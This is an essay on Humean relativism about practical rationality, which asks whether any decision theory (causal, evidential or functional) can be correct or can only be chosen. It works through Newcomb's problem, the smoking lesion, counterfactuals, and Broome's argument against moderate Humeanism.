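# Humean relativism about practical rationality: can a decision theory be correct, or only chosen?

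## What the view claims

Humean relativism about practical rationality is the view that acts, and rules for choosing acts, are rational only relative to what the agent wants or to the norms she accepts. Practical rationality is rationality in action, as opposed to belief. The view is named after David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that people use reason to find out how things are and what leads to what, but that what they do then depends on their passions.

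Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what will come of her options. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she chooses the act that would cause the best outcome in expectation. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act with the best expected outcome given the news that she performs it. Under functional decision theory (FDT), a newer proposal, she chooses the output that would be best for her decision procedure to give wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. These rival theories recommend the same act in everyday choices but different acts in some unusual ones, and philosophers have argued for decades over which theory is correct. The Humean relativist holds that none of them is. An agent can adopt one in light of what she wants, but no further fact makes her choice of theory right or wrong.

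### The argument in four steps

The argument for this answer relies on a distinction between descriptive claims, about what is the case, and normative claims, about what someone should do or believe.

1. By reasoning, an agent can establish only descriptive facts, including facts about what her actions would cause.
2. Supporters of rival decision theories can agree on all of those facts.
3. So reasoning does not single out one of the theories.
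4. So an agent can choose among them only on the basis of her desires, where a desire is any state that sets her a goal.

Agreement on the facts is not enough to reach step 3, since two students can accept the same axioms and disagree about a theorem because one of them has made a mistake. Step 2 therefore has to mean that a supporter of CDT and a supporter of EDT can accept every descriptive fact, make no mistake in reasoning, and still disagree. Garfinkel (2019) gives some grounds for thinking so in *Realism and Rationality*. He points out that the two camps agree on how any given agent will behave, what would result from giving an agent a particular algorithm, and how much money different agents tend to earn in the standard puzzle cases. They disagree about a further, normative question.

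Step 4 also needs more support. It assumes that desires are the only thing left to appeal to and that they are enough to settle the choice of theory. But two people who want only money can still disagree about whether to follow CDT or EDT, so a desire for money does not by itself determine which theory to follow.

Eight cases from the literature bear on the argument. Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills two boxes according to a forecast of the agent's choice, tests step 2. Desires that seem irrational although they rest on no false belief challenge step 1. So do people who reject induction, since anyone who establishes facts about the future already relies on a norm about what to believe. The Bomb case tests step 3, because an agent's success is a descriptive fact and some philosophers think it shows which theory is correct. Philosophers' continuing disagreement about Newcomb's problem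 also tests step 3, because if reasoning cannot settle it, it is puzzling what they disagree about. The other three cases concern step 4. An agent who prefers one box for its own sake seems to have a desire that functions as a decision theory. An agent who can rewrite her own decision rule has to choose one using only her desires and knowledge. A person who refuses the means to her own end raises the question of whether desires bear on choice at all without a norm connecting the two.

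### Hume on reason and passion

Step 1 comes from *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume divides reasoning into two kinds, demonstration from abstract ideas and probable reasoning about cause and effect, and argues that neither can move anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Someone who is indifferent to both a cause and its effect does not care that one produces the other. Reason can therefore direct an impulse but cannot produce one. It cannot oppose a passion either, because only a contrary impulse can hold an impulse back. Hume concludes that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions."

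Hume's second argument is that a passion does not represent anything, any more than being thirsty or being over five feet tall does. Falsehood is a mismatch between a representation and the thing it represents, so a passion cannot be false, and only what can be false can be contrary to reason. Hume allows only two loose senses in which people may call a passion unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or the person may choose means that will not achieve her end because she has misjudged causes and effects. Even then, strictly speaking, only the judgment is unreasonable. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it once someone corrects him. Where neither mistake is present, the passion is not contrary to reason, and Hume applies this even to someone who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched.

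Although Hume talks of causes, his text seems to support relativism about decision theories rather than CDT or any other single theory, because a follower of EDT can avoid both of the faults he names. She need not be mistaken about causes. She may know that her act will not bring about the good outcome and choose the act anyway because it would be good news.

The text is mostly about motivation, or what can move the will, whereas the four-step argument is about justification. Hull, in *Empirical and Rational Normativity*, separates two claims in Hume's maxim, a causal claim that only desires motivate and a normative claim about where legitimate "oughts" come from. Step 4 does not follow from the psychology alone, because someone can accept that nobody acts without a desire and still hold that people should not act on some desires.

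The label "Humean" names a modern position. Schroeder introduces it in *The Humean Theory of Reasons* with the example of a party where there will be dancing. Ronnie likes to dance and Bradley cannot stand it, so the dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go and for Bradley to stay away. On the Humean theory of reasons, every reason depends on the agent's psychology in the way that Ronnie's does. Schroeder defends a version of this theory but adds that there is an excellent case that Hume did not hold it. Scholars also dispute whether Hume thought there was any rational requirement to take the means to one's ends.

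### Expected utility takes desires as given

Standard decision theory can look like Hume's picture with numbers attached. Its central quantity is expected utility, the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In the version due to the statistician Leonard Savage, the formula for an act *f* is

U(*f*) = Σ u(*f*(s)) · P(s),

where s runs over the possible states of the world, P(s) is the agent's probability for a state, and u is the value to her of the outcome that the act has in it.

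The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates Savage's framework with the choice of whether to take an umbrella on a stroll. Without an umbrella, the walker has a very comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. With an umbrella, she has a fairly comfortable stroll either way. Suppose she values these outcomes at 10, 0 and 8, and puts the chance of rain at 0.3. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it has an expected utility of 8, so she takes it. If she had put the chance of rain below 0.2, she would have left it at home.

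The numbers come from her own preferences. A score of 8 for the fairly comfortable stroll means that she would be indifferent between having it for certain and entering a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of the best stroll and a 20 per cent chance of the worst. A second walker hates carrying things and rather likes getting wet. He gives the dry stroll 10, the wet one 6 and the stroll with the umbrella 5, so for him leaving the umbrella at home scores 8.8 and taking it scores 5. The two walkers agree about the weather but do opposite things, and the theory gives no grounds for calling either of them irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the approach as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate.

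Expected utility theory is not quite as permissive as Hume, because it requires preferences to be consistent with one another. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will trade A for B, trade B for C, and then pay to swap C for A, which leaves her where she began with less money. Her preferences need not rest on any false belief, so Hume's two faults do not obviously cover her case. A Humean can reply that she loses by her own standards, since she wanted to keep her money. That reply treats consistency as a means to her ends, so it is no stronger than the case for taking the means to one's ends.

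The stroll also shows why everyday choices don't help decide between rival decision theories. Carrying an umbrella neither causes rain nor gives any evidence of it, and the weather doesn't depend on a prediction about who will carry one. The theories differ in their supposition rules, which determine what else an agent should imagine changing when she imagines taking an option, and here there is nothing else to change. Her desires don't determine which supposition rule to use either, because they enter the formula as u, and the dispute is about how to calculate the probabilities that multiply u.

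### Four things people mean by denying that a theory is correct

Someone who finds the four-step argument persuasive might end up in any of several places, and writers on the subject often run them together. They differ in what they make of the sentence "CDT is correct", taken as a claim about what agents should do. (That agents who run a CDT algorithm earn a certain amount of money is a descriptive claim, which all sides can accept.)

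The first position is a kind of normative realism, the view that some claims about what people should do or believe are true independently of what anyone accepts. The British philosopher Derek Parfit, in a passage that Hull quotes, calls it subjectivism, on which our reasons for acting all depend on facts about what would fulfil our present desires or aims. This sounds Humean, and Schroeder's theory of reasons belongs to the same family. But "do what best fulfils your desires" is itself a normative claim, as Garfinkel insists, and on this view it holds for everyone. Our desires set our ends, but there is still a fact about how to pursue them. A subjectivist can therefore think that "CDT is correct" is true, which it would be if CDT gave the right account of what it is for an act to best fulfil one's desires under uncertainty.

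Parfit objects to making that fact descriptive by defining "she should do it" as "it maximises the expected fulfilment of her desires". Garfinkel illustrates the objection with a man who cares only about pleasure and pain. He can accept a year of torture in return for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion years of equally intense pleasure, plus a lollipop, which makes the expected value slightly positive. One theorist says that he should accept, and another, who favours caution about risk, says that he should not. They seem to have a real disagreement, but if the definition were right, the first would be stating a tautology and the second an obvious falsehood. Similarly, defining "rational" as "what CDT recommends" makes CDT trivially correct but does not answer the EDT supporter's question.

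For a relativist, by contrast, "CDT is correct" is incomplete, just as "these two events happened at the same time" has no truth value in physics until someone specifies a frame of reference. *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, an essay from the online rationalist community, defends a view of this sort and compares choosing a decision theory to choosing a programming language. It distinguishes eight things that "better" might mean. If a miracle overrode an agent's programming at the moment of choice, acting as CDT recommends would yield the better outcome, even against a reliable predictor. But among actual agents, those who act as EDT recommends do better. According to the essay, which comparison to use depends on what we want to achieve. This is good evidence that "better" is ambiguous, but weaker evidence that nothing favours one of the eight meanings over the rest, and the essay claims to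 make only a strong prima facie case.

An expressivist holds that someone who calls an act rational expresses a plan or an accepted norm rather than describing a fact. The crudest version turns "CDT is correct" into something like "Hurrah for choosing by consequences!" Unlike the relativist, the expressivist can assert that CDT is correct without adding "relative to" anything, and can disagree with anyone who denies it. Expressivism has a standing difficulty with grammar. Garfinkel notes that crude versions do not easily account for sentences such as "It's not true that either you should do X or you should do Y", in which the speaker does not seem to be cheering for anything.

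Error theorists read the sentence as an attempt to state a normative fact. They think there are no such facts, so the sentence is never true, and neither is "EDT is correct" or "FDT is correct". Garfinkel compares an error theorist who joins in debates about the correct decision theory to an atheist following a dispute over which god is the true one. He also points out that people often argue that there are no facts about what anyone should do, then mistakenly conclude that you should just do what you want. This doesn't follow, because the conclusion is itself a claim about what you should do.

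The slip matters for step 4. If the step means that an agent *should* choose a decision theory by her desires, it is a normative claim, and the argument leads to the realism it was meant to avoid. The relativist has to read it as the weaker claim that, once the facts are known, any verdict on the theories will be relative to something the agent wants or accepts, and that no further norm binds her regardless of what she wants.

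### Relativism about morality and relativism about rationality

Most of the controversy over Humean views has concerned morality. The standard worry, as Schroeder gives it, is that if Katie needs help, that seems to be a reason for anyone to help her, yet it is hard to believe that everyone has a desire that would explain this reason. Gilbert Harman concluded that moral claims bind only people who have implicitly entered into certain agreements. Philippa Foot concluded, in work she later disowned, that moral claims give reasons only to people who care about morality. John Mackie, on one reading, concluded that moral claims are uniformly false. All three started from a thesis about what reasons people have, and none of their conclusions requires doubting that there are facts about rationality. Someone who accepts any of them can still believe that everyone, whatever their ends, ought to pursue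 those ends by the correct decision theory.

Wei Dai, a regular contributor to debates on decision theory, objected in a comment on Garfinkel's post that few people deny all normative facts. He more often meets people who are realists about rationality but relativists, subjectivists or anti-realists about morality. His earlier *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* lists these as separate positions. On the fifth alternative, there are facts about rationality but none about what everyone should value. On the sixth, there are no normative facts at all, and no agreed way to determine which decision theory "wins" overall. Only the sixth leaves room for relativism about practical rationality. A Humean view of rationality may also be separable from relativism about morality. *'Humean' Rationality, Morality, and Reasons for Action* (1988), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Wisconsin,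 defends a preference-based account of practical reason and denies that it leads to extreme ethical relativism.

Garfinkel replied to Wei Dai that the middle position is harder to hold than it looks, because nearly all the standard arguments against moral facts work equally well against facts about rationality. If it is mysterious what a moral "should" could be, a rational "should" is just as mysterious. He was also impressed by an argument from the philosopher Sharon Street. Natural selection did not directly favour accurate intuitions about what people ought to do, so it would be surprising if those intuitions matched any independent facts. The argument applies to rationality as well as morality.

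The natural defence of the middle position is that claims about rationality are conditional and therefore harmless. "If you want to get to the bakery, turn left" appears to report a fact about the route, and another commenter on the post argued that most claims about what people should do given their goals are similar. Garfinkel answered with an example in which Alice says that meat is the most effective source of protein, so anyone who wants protein should eat meat. Bob replies that nobody should eat meat, however much they want protein. If Bob has contradicted Alice's conclusion without disputing her facts about protein, she claimed more than those facts when she said "should". The commenter thought Alice was only assuming that people also have the usual other goals, and the two did not resolve the disagreement.

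## Newcomb's problem: agreeing on the facts and disagreeing about the choice

Step 2 of the argument needs a case in which people agree on all the facts, make no mistake in reasoning, and still disagree about what to do. Newcomb's problem is the usual candidate. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Nozick introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969).

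An agent has two boxes in front of her. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice. If he expected her to take only the opaque box, he put the million in it, and if he expected her to take both, he left it empty. He is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. She knows all of this, and that nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box.

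| | He forecast one box | He forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing "dominates" one-boxing, which means that it pays more whatever the predictor has done, and in either column the difference is $1,000. On the other hand, 99 out of 100 one-boxers leave with $1 million, while 99 out of 100 two-boxers leave with $1,000. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem* quotes Nozick's remark that people divide almost evenly on the problem, with each half thinking the other is just being silly.

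### One formula and three supposition rules

CDT, EDT and FDT all tell the agent to maximise expected utility. They share the formula

EU(A) = Σ u(o) · P_A(o),

where u(o) is again the value of an outcome to the agent, and P_A(o) is the probability she gives it when she supposes that she takes option A. Each theory has its own supposition rule for getting from her present probabilities to P_A:

- EDT: P_A(o) = P(o | A). She supposes that she has learned that she does A, and updates on the news.
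- CDT: P_A(o) = P(o | do(A)). She supposes that something sets her act to A, changes whatever the act would cause, and leaves the rest alone.
- FDT: P_A(o) = P(o | do(her procedure outputs A)). She supposes that her decision procedure gives a different output, and changes whatever depends on that output, including other people's predictions of it.

Collins (1996), in *Supposition and Choice*, gives a neutral formula of this kind for CDT and EDT and argues that they disagree only about how to revise one's probabilities. James Joyce (1999) gave the two theories a unified treatment by proving a representation theorem, which shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions ranks her options as if by expected utility. Joyce's theorem yields either CDT or EDT, depending on how one interprets the probability in the formula (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*).

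Fusco gives a simple example in which the rules for EDT and CDT give different results. Someone who doesn't know how rich she is thinks about buying a Rolex. Buying one would be evidence that she is rich, but it would also make her poorer.

Collins compares the two rules using a picture from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Each point on a table represents a way the world might be, and mud covers the table, thickest where the agent thinks the truth most likely lies. If she is evenly undecided between taking one box and taking both, 49.5% of the mud lies where she takes only the opaque box and it is full, and 0.5% where she takes only the opaque box and it is empty. Another 0.5% lies where she takes both and the opaque box is full, and the remaining 49.5% where she takes both and the opaque box is empty.

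Now she supposes that she takes one box. If she follows EDT, she wipes away all the mud on the two-box worlds, and 99% of what remains is on worlds where the box is full. If she follows CDT, she keeps all the mud and slides each bit from a two-box world to the most similar one-box world. That world has the same box contents, because her act doesn't affect them, so the mud ends up half on "full" and half on "empty". Collins does not discuss FDT, but it fits the picture. If she follows FDT, she also slides the mud, but she lets the prediction change along with her procedure and keeps the predictor's error rate fixed. Most of the mud on "both boxes, empty" then goes to "one box, full", and 99% of the total ends up on "full".

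The rest is arithmetic. EDT uses the conditional probabilities of 99% and 1%, as Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, sets them out:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

In the CDT calculation, let q be the agent's probability that the box is already full. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000, which comes to q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. So CDT favours taking both boxes by $1,000, whatever q is. FDT gives the same figures as EDT here and recommends taking one box.

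The predictor doesn't have to be very good for this conflict to arise. If his accuracy is p, EDT favours one box when p × $1,000,000 is greater than (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, that is, when p exceeds 50.05%. FDT has no such threshold, because its recommendation depends on how he makes his forecasts. If he went by people's shoe size, and shoe size correlated with their choices, his forecast would not depend on the output of anyone's decision procedure, and a follower of FDT would take both boxes.

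### The smoking lesion

FDT and EDT recommend different choices in a second standard case. Suppose some people have a lesion that makes them inclined to smoke and, separately, gives them cancer, while smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. An agent would enjoy smoking but cares much more about staying healthy. Should the correlation between smoking and cancer deter her from smoking?

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, uses a version about chewing gum, because everybody knows that smoking causes cancer. In his version, a gene makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die of an abscess and 99% of non-chewers do. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%, so chewing lowers the risk in both groups. But suppose that 95% of chewers have the gene and only 5% of non-chewers do. Then about 85% of all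 chewers die, against about 15% of non-chewers, and learning that you chew gum is evidence that you are at higher risk. An agent who simply conditions on her act will not chew. A follower of CDT will, because chewing lowers her risk by between three and ten percentage points, whatever the chance that she has the gene.

Yudkowsky's theory, a forerunner of FDT, also recommends that she chew, although it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The gene doesn't run her decision procedure or predict its output, so she has no reason to imagine the gene changing when she imagines a different output.

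Supporters of EDT reply with the tickle defence. Presumably the gene works by giving people an urge to chew. If the agent has noticed whether she has the urge, she already has the evidence that her act would have given her, and EDT lets her chew. The blog post *Against Newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) follows an exchange on this point. Arif Ahmed, citing the philosopher David Lewis, doubts that people always know their own motives, since unconscious desires can also move them. José Luis Bermúdez answers that an agent who didn't know her own probabilities and utilities could not work out what each theory recommends, and so would not face the dilemma. But the defence may also change EDT's advice in Newcomb's problem. Ellery Eells argued that it leads a follower of EDT to take both boxes there as well. The figure of $990,000 assumes that her choice is still evidence about the prediction.

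Nozick had asked one-boxers what difference justifies ignoring dominance in his problem but following it in cases like the gum. Yudkowsky answers that even a follower of CDT would commit to one-boxing if she could do so before the prediction, because her commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would have no such reason to commit to avoiding gum.

### What both sides accept

That difference between the cases is real, and a two-boxer can admit it while denying that it matters once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty. She can respond similarly to each consideration a one-boxer raises. The two can agree that the contents of the box are fixed, that taking one box does not cause the million to be there, and that one-boxers nearly always find it there. They can also agree that if only the agent's act had changed at the last moment, she would have gained $1,000 by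 taking both boxes, and that if her decision procedure had been different from the start, the prediction would probably have been different too.

Agreement of this kind led Garfinkel, in *Realism and Rationality*, to call the dispute normative. He makes a similar point about comparing algorithms. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Garfinkel says that which algorithm does best depends on whether we imagine that one player had been born with a different algorithm or that both had. Everyone can accept the answer to each comparison, but those answers don't determine which comparison to use.

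The argument is persuasive if the list of agreed facts is complete. Two items are less secure than the rest: claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently (counterfactuals) and claims about what she is able to do.

### Do they agree about the counterfactuals?

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), says the two camps rely on different conditionals. One-boxers are impressed by "If I take one box I will be a millionaire", and two-boxers like Lewis by a conditional with "would", that if they left the transparent box behind, they would be $1,000 worse off than they will be by taking both. If each side accepted the other's conditional, Garfinkel's claim would hold.

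Some one-boxers don't accept the two-boxers' sentence. They think that if the agent were to take one box, the predictor would have forecast it, and she would be rich. This is called a backtracking counterfactual, because it goes from a later event to an earlier one. Lewis thought that counterfactuals were vague and that we usually resolve this by holding the past fixed, as when we say that if nobody had struck the match, it wouldn't have lit. But in some contexts we do backtrack, and say that if the match hadn't lit, nobody would have struck it. The philosopher Terence Horgan, whose work thiagovscoelho summarises, argued that Newcomb's problem is one of these contexts. *Two-boxing is irrational* also questions whether "would" in English must have the reading that two-boxers need.

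This looks like a factual disagreement, but probably not one that matters for the choice. If linguists showed that the English "would" always backtracks, a two-boxer could invent a new word for the counterfactual that holds the past fixed and deliberate with that. If they showed instead that "would" always holds the past fixed, a one-boxer could invent a word for the backtracking counterfactual. Once the two readings are separated, both sides can accept that the prediction depends on the choice in one sense of "if" and not in the other. They still disagree about which sense to use in deciding, which is how Garfinkel described the dispute.

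Ordinary reasoning may be able to settle one part of the debate about backtracking, though. John Martin Fischer claimed that a two-boxer can accept the backtracking counterfactuals and keep the dominance argument. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, replies that Fischer's argument for this claim fails. They disagree about what follows from what, so one of them has presumably made a mistake. This means at least some people on the two sides don't meet the condition in step 2 that nobody is reasoning badly.

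### Do they agree about the options?

Horgan illustrated the second difficulty with two arguments about a perfect predictor. Both assume that an agent should choose the act with the better outcome among those she has the power to bring about.

The two-boxer reasons that the million is either there or it isn't. If it is, the agent has the power to get $1,001,000 or $1,000,000. If it isn't, she has the power to get $1,000 or nothing. Either way, she gets more by taking both boxes. The one-boxer starts from the agent's knowledge that the forecast will match her act, which she has before she knows what she will do. The agent therefore lacks the power to prove the predictor wrong. She has the power to get $1,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking one, so the one-boxer concludes that she does better by taking one.

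These two people share a norm and disagree about what the agent can do, which is the reverse of what Garfinkel describes. The relativist can treat "power" the same way as "would". If we hold the contents of the box fixed, the agent can get one set of outcomes, and if we hold the predictor's accuracy fixed, she can get another. Both sides can accept both statements. But this reply is weaker for "power" than for "would", because many philosophers think that there is a fact about what people are able to do, and that choosing a definition doesn't settle debates about free will. If there is such a fact, one party to Horgan's exchange is wrong about it, and step 2 fails for that pair.

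Philosophers also disagree about what a decision is. Hoefer, Viger and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, compare a decision to a golf swing, which has to include a follow-through after the ball has gone. On their view, a decision is an extended process that has to cohere with the rest of the agent's psychology over time, and this gives her choice and the prediction a common cause. They conclude that the standard argument for two-boxing is mistaken. FDT changes the options in a different way. The A in the shared formula is a single act for CDT and EDT, but for FDT it is the output of a procedure that may run in several places.

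A few writers reject the problem altogether. Maitzen and Wilson, in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, argue that its set-up involves a regress and is ill-formed. thiagovscoelho argues that nobody could rationally believe she was facing it. To know that her act will match the forecast, she would have to know both what the forecast was and what she will do, and then she would no longer be deciding. He allows that she might instead know of a mechanism linking the two, but thinks the mechanism would either leave her nothing to decide or stop giving her that knowledge. The argument seems too strong, since I can be confident that a good thermometer will match tomorrow's temperature without knowing either the reading or the temperature. A record of correct forecasts about people who deliberated freely seems to give the agent the same sort of confidence, particularly when the predictor is only 99% accurate.

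### A causal bias in the Humean premise

According to Step 1, reason establishes descriptive facts, including facts about what the agent's actions would cause. A Humean thinking of Hume's merchant might go further and say that desire sets the end and reason's only practical task is to find which acts would bring it about. This would settle the dispute between the theories in advance, because it defines reason's task in CDT's terms. An agent who wants money would use reason to learn that taking both boxes would cause her to have $1,000 more than taking one, and she would learn nothing else that bears on the choice.

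Relativism about decision theories needs a neutral version of the premise, on which we can discover more by reason than causal connections. It is also a descriptive fact that one-boxing would be excellent evidence of a million, and that the prediction depends on what the agent's decision procedure outputs. An agent who knows about the causal, evidential and logical connections between her choice and the money cannot tell from her desire for money which kind of connection to act on.

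A supporter of CDT may object that there was no bias to correct. On this view, taking a means to an end is doing something in order to bring the end about, and someone who one-boxes while knowing that it brings nothing about is collecting good news instead of pursuing her goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a good decision aims at the good and not just at signs of it. The objection has some force, because "means" does sound like a causal word. But supporters of EDT and FDT will say that the agent's end is to have the million, and that nearly everyone who has it took one box. They can appeal to that end without using the word "means". The theories therefore disagree partly about whether pursuing an end is by its nature a causal matter, and a Humean who assumes an answer in step 1 is no longer neutral between them.

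Collins gives a different reason not to treat CDT as the natural Humean theory. Humeans about motivation hold that desires are distinct from beliefs, while their opponents suggest that desiring something might be the same as believing that it would be good. Lewis, who sided with Hume, proved that adding this suggestion to decision theory makes the theory trivial, because it would then work only for agents who were already certain of the relevant matters or indifferent about them. His proof assumes, as EDT does, that an agent works out how much she desires something by conditioning.

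Collins shows that Lewis's result against treating desire as belief disappears if, instead of conditioning on a proposition, we move each world's probability to the most similar world where the proposition is true. The argument gives good worlds a value of 1 and all others a value of 0. The proposition that a raise would be good is then true at each world for which the most similar world where I get a raise is a good one. The expected value of a raise, calculated as CDT does, is exactly the probability of that proposition. So Lewis, a leading modern defender of Hume, also helped found CDT, the only one of the two theories on which desire could be belief. Lewis replied that desire depends on how good the news would be, while choice depends on what an act would cause, so conditioning is the right tool for studying desire. Collins finds this reply weak and suspects that the ordinary idea of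 desire is indeterminate between the two. None of this shows that CDT is false or that Humeans must reject it, since a view about what desires are is not a view about how to act on them.

### Lewis and Horgan on the stalemate

One-boxers like to ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. The Bomb case raises the issue of whether that taunt has any force, but Lewis's discussion of it matters here for what he concluded about argument. He replied that two-boxers never had a chance at the million, because the predictor had reserved it for irrational people. He wanted to know whether one-boxers would have to accept that a good enough predictor can reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be. If they did, getting the million would not show, by anyone's standards, that one-boxing is rational.

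Lewis imagined that the predictor instead announces that he will leave the million only for people he expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standards. If one-boxing is irrational, he rewards predicted one-boxers, so one-boxing becomes excellent evidence of a million and EDT recommends it. If two-boxing is irrational, EDT recommends two-boxing by the same reasoning. If the two options are tied, neither is irrational and he never leaves the million, but then two-boxing is better by $1,000 and they aren't tied. Each case leads to a contradiction, so the predictor cannot carry out his plan.

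A follower of EDT can therefore consistently deny that anyone could knowingly lose out by being rational. Two-boxers can still maintain that the one-boxers' million proves nothing, while one-boxers take it to prove a great deal. "So it's a standoff", Lewis wrote. Each side judges the evidence by the conception of rationality that the evidence was supposed to test.

Horgan reached a similar verdict in his 1985 paper, *Newcomb's Problem: A Stalemate*, although he favoured one-boxing. He could not establish that one-boxing was the only rational policy, because each of his two arguments from power is compelling to someone who already agrees about what to hold fixed, but neither gives the other party a reason to hold something different fixed.

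We should expect a stalemate like this if there is no fact about which theory is correct, so it gives the relativist some support. That support is limited, because several other explanations predict the stalemate equally well. Lewis continued to hold that two-boxing is rational, and he had no need to give that view up, because someone can be right and still fail to convince an opponent. Horgan, in *Essays on Paradoxes*, came to think that the ordinary concept of practical rationality contains several standards that can directly conflict. On that view, norms do bind the agent, but she cannot satisfy them all in this case. Collins notices that people who share the same everyday psychology split irreconcilably over the boxes, and takes this to suggest that the concept is indeterminate here. Indeterminacy in one strange case would still leave plenty of determinate facts about rationality in others.

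In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells defend two-boxing, but they think the usual argument for it rests on a false principle, causal dominance. They offer counterexamples to that principle and defend two-boxing on other grounds. If counterexamples can lead people to give up a principle whose conclusion they like, then reasoning has some influence on this debate, although it has not yet settled it.

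The gum case also makes it harder to infer from the stalemate that there is no fact about which choice is rational. Both sides can again agree about the gene, the death rates and every counterfactual, yet they disagree much less about what to do. Nozick granted that following dominance was less clearly right in Newcomb's problem than in cases of that kind, and Yudkowsky, a one-boxer, chews the gum. A relativist can reply that most people's inclinations happen to agree about gum and not about boxes, but then has to explain why, since agreement on the facts doesn't explain the stalemate by itself.

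## Preferring one box for its own sake: can a desire replace a decision theory?

Carla and Edith want money and nothing else, and an extra dollar is worth the same to each of them. They agree on every fact about the predictor and the boxes. Carla follows CDT and takes both boxes, while Edith follows EDT and takes one. According to step 4 of the relativist's argument, each can choose her theory only on the basis of her desires, yet their desires seem the same. So the relativist has to find some other difference between them, and it can't be in their beliefs about the facts.

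### Valuing the act itself

Perhaps Edith likes taking one box for its own sake. People care about what they do as well as what they get. A commenter on *Decision Theory Anti-realism* pointed out that agents can even have preferences about decision processes, such as how risky or complicated they are.

Suppose Carla comes to like taking one box, for its own sake, as much as she would like $1,500. This adds $1,500 to the value of one-boxing whether the opaque box is full or empty. If q is her probability that it is full, one box is now worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,500 to her, and both boxes are still worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. She takes one box, as she would with any liking worth more than $1,000. Edith would need a liking worth more than $979,000 to take both boxes, because she values one box at $990,000 and both at $11,000.

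Neither woman has changed her decision theory. Carla has acquired a new preference, included it in her utilities, and calculated as before. She is like the walker who leaves his umbrella at home because he hates carrying things.

Carla's other choices show that she still doesn't follow EDT. If the transparent box held $2,000, she would go back to taking both boxes, whereas Edith would keep taking one until the transparent box held $980,000. If the predictor decided whether to fill the opaque box by tossing a coin, Carla would still give up $1,000 for the pleasure of taking one box, but Edith would take both, because her choice would no longer be evidence of what the opaque box held.

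We could give Carla a more discriminating taste, so that her choices matched Edith's in every case. She would have to like each act by exactly the amount by which its expected utility according to EDT exceeds its expected utility according to CDT. In Newcomb's problem she would then like one-boxing $980,000 more than two-boxing, and in the coin-toss case she would like them equally. But we can specify this taste only by using EDT's formula. In effect, Carla now wants to do what EDT recommends to someone who wants money, and this desire can replace a decision theory because its content includes one.

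It also doesn't fit the original puzzle, in which Edith takes one box because she wants the million, not because she is fond of EDT.

### Describing outcomes finely enough to fit any choice

We could easily turn Carla into a one-boxer because nothing restricted how we described her outcomes. We changed "a million dollars" to "a million dollars, having taken one box". The philosopher John Broome used this freedom to argue against moderate Humeanism in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991) and a chapter, *Can a Humean be Moderate?* (1993). *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defines moderate Humeanism as the view that any coherent set of preferences should be rationally acceptable. Broome argues that this view collapses into extreme Humeanism, which accepts any preferences, coherent or not.

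Consider a buyer who prefers car B to car A because B is faster, C to B because C is safer, and A to C because A is more beautiful. Her preferences violate transitivity, the consistency requirement that rules out such circles, so the moderate Humean wants to call them incoherent. But the buyer can reply that we have described her options too crudely. Owning A after turning down B is one outcome, and owning A after turning down C is another. If she divides up B and C in the same way, the three cars become six outcomes, and none of them appears in more than one of her preferences, so there is no circle. Anyone can do this with any set of preferences. Transitivity then rules nothing out, and the moderate Humean has no grounds for criticising anybody.

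Pointing to the money the buyer loses by trading in circles doesn't help, because she can redescribe that loss too. The commenter on *Decision Theory Anti-realism* imagines buying a used sedan for $10,000, paying $5 to swap it for a motorcycle and another $5 to swap the motorcycle for a sports car, then selling the sports car for $9,995. He ends up $15 poorer, but he has had the use of three vehicles, which may well be worth $15 to him.

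Broome's remedy is a further rational constraint on which differences between outcomes an agent may care about. If reason requires the buyer to be indifferent between owning A after turning down B and owning A after turning down C, she can't count them as two outcomes, and her preferences are circular again. No Humean can accept this constraint, because it restricts the content of desires, and Broome concludes that Humeanism is false.

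*Rational preferences and reindividuation* replies that standard decision theory presupposes a description of the problem that already captures everything relevant to the agent. The theory doesn't determine whether that description is legitimate. So a moderate Humean can first ask what the buyer cares about, and then apply transitivity. If she doesn't care which car she turned down, she can't appeal to that difference to make her preferences coherent. The reply seems good, provided that there is a fact about what she cares about beyond the pattern of her choices. Someone who thinks that preferences are just dispositions to choose can't use it.

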